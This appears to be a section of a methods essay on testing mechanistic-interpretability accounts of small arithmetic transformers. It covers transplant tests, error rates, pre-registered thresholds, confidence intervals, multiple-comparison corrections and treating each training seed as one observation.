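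The first two verdicts are the strongest because they require no assumptions about the network's internals. A network that looks one column ahead and guesses whenever it meets a 9 has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 such problems right ($0.5^{20}$). Rejecting the account that the network looks two columns ahead requires problems in which the carry crosses at least two 9s. Correct answers on cascades don't prove that the network follows the full rule, since an accurate estimate of the sum's size would give the same answers. But the one-layer network of Quirke and Barez gets some cascades wrong, which is enough to reject the full rule for that network.

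Rejecting a proposed location for the carry does not rule out the algorithm. However, an account loses much of its content if its supporters respond to every failure by saying that the carry must be somewhere else. In a small adder, researchers can test every layer and position. If they don't find the carry at any of them, alone or in groups, that begins to count against the algorithm too.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how an unspecific effect can look like a successful transplant. One attention head in the language model Qwen2.5-7B seemed a good candidate for storing which operation a prompt asks for. Removing it and four other heads impaired the addition and subtraction of clock times, probes could read task information from the heads, and restoring the candidate head's own output at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Transplanting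 its output from an addition prompt (the donor) into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. But a donor that asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt raised it by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to the operation.

In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads each repaired most of the damage when restored at the prompt, but none passed the transplant test. Quirke doesn't conclude that these models have no transferable representation of the operation, because one could be in parts the experiments didn't cover.

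Failed readings are even less conclusive. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied directions that make a language model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite, when added to its activations. Nadaf expected to find cases where the right answer could be read from the intermediate layers but the directions didn't work. This happened in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 combinations, the directions worked, but applying the model's own output conversion to the intermediate layers hardly ever ranked the right answer among the top ten words. A small neural network could then read the answer in 5 of those 10, where the first reading had failed because the answer was in a different form from the one that method reads.

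### Could the test have caught a false account?

How strongly a result counts depends on two error rates. A test can miss a carry that is there, and it can report one that isn't. Let $s$ be the share of true accounts that pass the test and $f$ the share of false accounts that pass. A pass is then $s/f$ times as likely if the account is true, and a failure is $(1-f)/(1-s)$ times as likely if it is false. Here are three made-up tests:

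| True accounts that pass | False accounts that pass | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 |

The first test is severe, as defined earlier. The second often misses real carries, so failing it is almost no evidence against an account. The third is so lenient that passing it is little evidence in an account's favor.

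Estimating $s$ requires networks whose algorithm is known because someone built it in. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. These transformers are very different from trained networks because most of their weights and activations are zero, so a test that works on them may fail on a trained network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to follow known algorithms, most of them compiled with Tracr. They assigned each value in the algorithm to a part of the network and penalised the network in training for three things:

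- a wrong answer in a normal run,
- a wrong answer after a transplant into an assigned part, where the algorithm specifies what the new answer should be,
- any change in the answer after a transplant into a part with no assigned role.

The third penalty was essential. Without it, the assigned parts responded correctly to the transplants, but other parts also influenced the answer.

The researchers then used 16 of the networks to compare methods that search for the connections a network uses. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found two of the methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, about equally good. On these networks, where the true connections are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But the networks are very small, and each has only one algorithm. Their gradients are also unusually small, which may put methods that rely on gradients at a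 disadvantage. Zeroing parts with no assigned role still affected the output, so either the built-in circuits are incomplete or, as many researchers believe, zero ablation is unreliable.

For an account of carrying, one could train two networks this way, one with the full rule and one with the neighbour rule. The planned tests should confirm the full rule in the first network and reject it in the second. Before that, a handmade network is useful for finding programming mistakes. The script *TinyAdder*, for example, builds a transformer for ten-digit addition from nine distinct numbers.

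To estimate $f$, the researcher runs the same tests with deliberately false accounts or shuffled labels, as described earlier for learned directions. Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?* that shuffled labels can expose a problem that random directions miss. In this study, language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models use that hint again when they explain their answers.

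In one model, changing the activations along a direction fitted to the hint affected the explanation, but most of this effect came from the fitting procedure and not from the hint. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Without that comparison, the model would have appeared to be using the hint, because the original direction predicted the hint very well ($R^2$ = 0.95) and had a larger effect than comparable random directions. Researchers testing a carry direction should also compare it with one fitted to scrambled labels, and check that the two directions change the activations by similar amounts.

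A known mechanism is a useful check only if it resembles the suspected one. Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract modulo 10, all of which learned the task perfectly. Only one held the requested operation in a compact form at the position that states it. In that network, the intervention produced the other operation's answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control of the same size. The other two networks had no such compact state to detect, so Quirke counts them as inconclusive. In Qwen, a similar intervention raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The failed transplants were attempts to override an explicit request, so the success with open prompts doesn't show that the method could have worked in those cases.

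### What to fix before the decisive test

According to Lee and colleagues, a claim that a part of a network causes some behaviour is falsifiable only if there are clear criteria for success and failure. Researchers need to set these criteria before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to call 70% interchange accuracy a success just because the experiment produced 70%.

McCann set four numerical bars before analysing the bracket network:

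| What the bar compares | Threshold | Result | Could the account have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities of the account and the network (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 1.74 times the threshold | Yes |
| Their weights, after aligning equivalent versions (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Predicted and measured effects of patches (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Passed | No |
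| Predicted and measured effects of ablations (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Passed | No |

The network narrowly missed the first threshold, and because that threshold was fixed in advance, McCann reports a miss. The network still gave the right answers an average probability of about 99.98%. The account could not fail the other three thresholds because it consisted of the network's own weights, rearranged and labelled. Only the first threshold was therefore informative, and it tested the network's answers, not its internals. Setting a threshold in advance helps only if a false account could miss it. A carry transplant test, for example, could require the predicted digit in at least 90% of cascades. In those cases, an activation that holds only the neighbouring column's state would give the wrong digit.

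The second thing to settle is which problems to use for which purpose. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, one for developing the method, one for choosing details such as the layer, and one for the final test, and analysed the final set only once. Eftekharizadeh never chose the layer by how well the intervention worked there. For an adder, problems with the same carry-determining digits belong in the same set, as with probes.

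The problems that suggested an account shouldn't also be used to confirm it. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum report by a single author, gives a direct example. The author trained a three-layer transformer with 599,296 parameters to add three-digit numbers. Probes read the answer digits perfectly and the carries almost perfectly, and patching some attention components had strong, specific effects. The author then froze the candidate mechanisms and tested them on untouched data, where the patches had to work in both directions and leave unrelated digits alone. Some candidates passed and others failed, including some that had fitted the arithmetic very well on the problems where the author found them. The post doesn't give the number of each, and one informal report is weak evidence of how often this happens.

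In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn a grammar rule, such as using "she" after a girl's name, and lose it later in training. They published the results of all 42 predictions they had registered in advance, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also named seven results that would count as falsifying part of their explanation, and two of them occurred.

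One of the two results was that a model trained on web text still followed the rule on 77% of the test items, which contradicted the claim that all such models would end up following it less than half the time. The researchers gave up that claim but kept a separate prediction about when the rule is lost, which had passed its own test. The other result was that adding examples of the rule back into the training text never restored it.

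They counted a prediction that missed by 0.008 as a failure, and they declared one successful prediction unscoreable because the change to the training text had damaged unrelated abilities in two of three models. Arithmetic researchers could use the same kind of rule to exclude any patch that often changes digits the carry can't affect. They would have to set the rule before checking whether the patch supports the account.

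### Amending an account

A failed account is often partly right, so forbidding amendments would be wasteful. But an amended account, such as the repaired subtraction map, fits the old results because researchers changed it to fit them, so it needs new evidence. How much it needs depends on the change.

| Amendment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A correction to the wording that leaves every prediction the same | None |
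| The carry moves to another layer, position or group of heads | New problems on the same network |
| The rule for the carry changes | New problems on which the old and new rules give different answers |
| The claim now covers other networks | Newly trained networks |

Li and Sreedhar's attempt to restore the rule failed, possibly because about a third of the added examples came too late in training. They then amended their plan and registered a new experiment that added all the examples early. The registration is dated after the first results but before any of the new runs. This experiment failed too, which made the timing explanation much less plausible. They have also set aside three more random seeds for a replication and haven't yet looked at any results from them.

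Even with new data for each test, a false account can pass by chance if it is amended many times. If each false version has a 5% chance of passing, and a researcher tries five versions on five new sets of problems, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Eftekharizadeh's stricter rule forbids the researcher from replacing the method and trying again after a failure on the final test. For a small adder, where new problems are very easy to generate, it seems reasonable to allow amendments but report every version and use a stricter threshold for each new one.

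### How many problems?

Interchange accuracy is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. If $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 184 successes in 200 pairs with opposite carries, the accuracy is 92% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. If the threshold was 90%, this result doesn't show that the true accuracy is above it.

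The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty receiving problems with ten donors each also make 200 pairs, but one unusual receiving problem affects ten of them. A simple remedy is to resample whole receiving problems, with all their donors, many times and see how much the accuracy varies.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ problems is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

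$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 300 problems finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when there are no successes. In one of Quirke's experiments, adding a direction for the other operation never produced that operation's answer in 32 attempts. Quirke gives an upper bound of 10.9%, slightly more than 3/32, because a two-sided interval puts only 2.5% in each tail. This is below the 30% that Quirke had chosen in advance as the effect worth detecting, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

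The bound on an account's failure rate applies only to the mix of problems in the test. After 10,000 random problems without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. But a carry crosses three given columns in only about five of those problems. For such cases, the exact bound is 45%, so an account could be wrong about nearly half of them and still pass the test.

### Searching many places

Quirke and colleagues' five-digit adder has 152 nodes. If none of them held the carry and a researcher tested each one at the 5% level, about eight would appear to hold it by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each node would need a p-value below 0.00033.

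That can be too strict when several nodes really do have an effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Quirke uses for some of the tests on language models, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The researcher then accepts the first $k$ nodes. If the procedure's assumptions about how the tests are related hold, the expected share of false finds among these nodes is at most 5%. For $k = 10$, for example, the tenth smallest of 152 p-values would have to be below 0.0033.

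Searching many nodes also exaggerates the best node's score. Suppose none of the 152 nodes has a real effect, so the network ranks the predicted answer above its rival half the time, and the researcher tests each node on 100 pairs. If the nodes' scores vary independently, the best one will score about 63% on average, but only about 50% on new problems. A separate confirmation set corrects this estimate and limits the tests to the few remaining candidates.

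*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the result with that of networks known to lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scan study from 2009 in which standard methods, with no correction for multiple tests, found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If the researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ such copies, the p-value is

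$$\frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ random copies of the network, the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are just enough to get below 5%. With a Bonferroni correction for 152 nodes, one would need more than 3,000. Comparing the best node in the real network with the best node in each copy takes far fewer copies, because each copy then has the same opportunity to produce a node that scores well by chance. Random networks are easy to beat, however, and a network trained to use the neighbour rule would be a harder comparison.

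### When the unit is a network

Testing one network on a thousand more problems makes the result for that network more precise, but it doesn't show what another network would learn. For a claim such as "transformers trained on addition learn to resolve cascades", each training run with its own random seed counts as one observation, so a study that tests three networks on 10,000 problems each has a sample size of three.

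Three runs can show little about how common a feature is. One of Quirke's three modulo-10 networks had a compact state for the operation, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of networks with such a state. If all three had had one, the lower limit would still be only 29%. With ten out of ten, it would be 69%.

Quirke and colleagues found the values their account requires in all 27 of their accurate networks that can add. If these networks were independent draws from one training procedure, the rule of three would put the share of such networks lacking those values below about 11%. But the networks differ in size and some started from the weights of others, so they don't meet that condition.

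Comparing networks trained from different seeds can also show whether a claim is about the algorithm or about the coordinates in which one network represents it. McCann applied the description of the first bracket network to networks from other seeds, in causal tests that the description could fail. It failed them, with correlations between predicted and measured effects of only 0.52 to 0.69, against a threshold of 0.99. McCann then proposed that the networks represent the same information in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. Tools fitted to one network's activations didn't work on another's until McCann applied a fitted rotation, and the same was true of nine Pythia-70m language models that weren't in the first study. This supports the proposed rotation but doesn't prove that all the networks use the same algorithm, because different algorithms can hold the same information.
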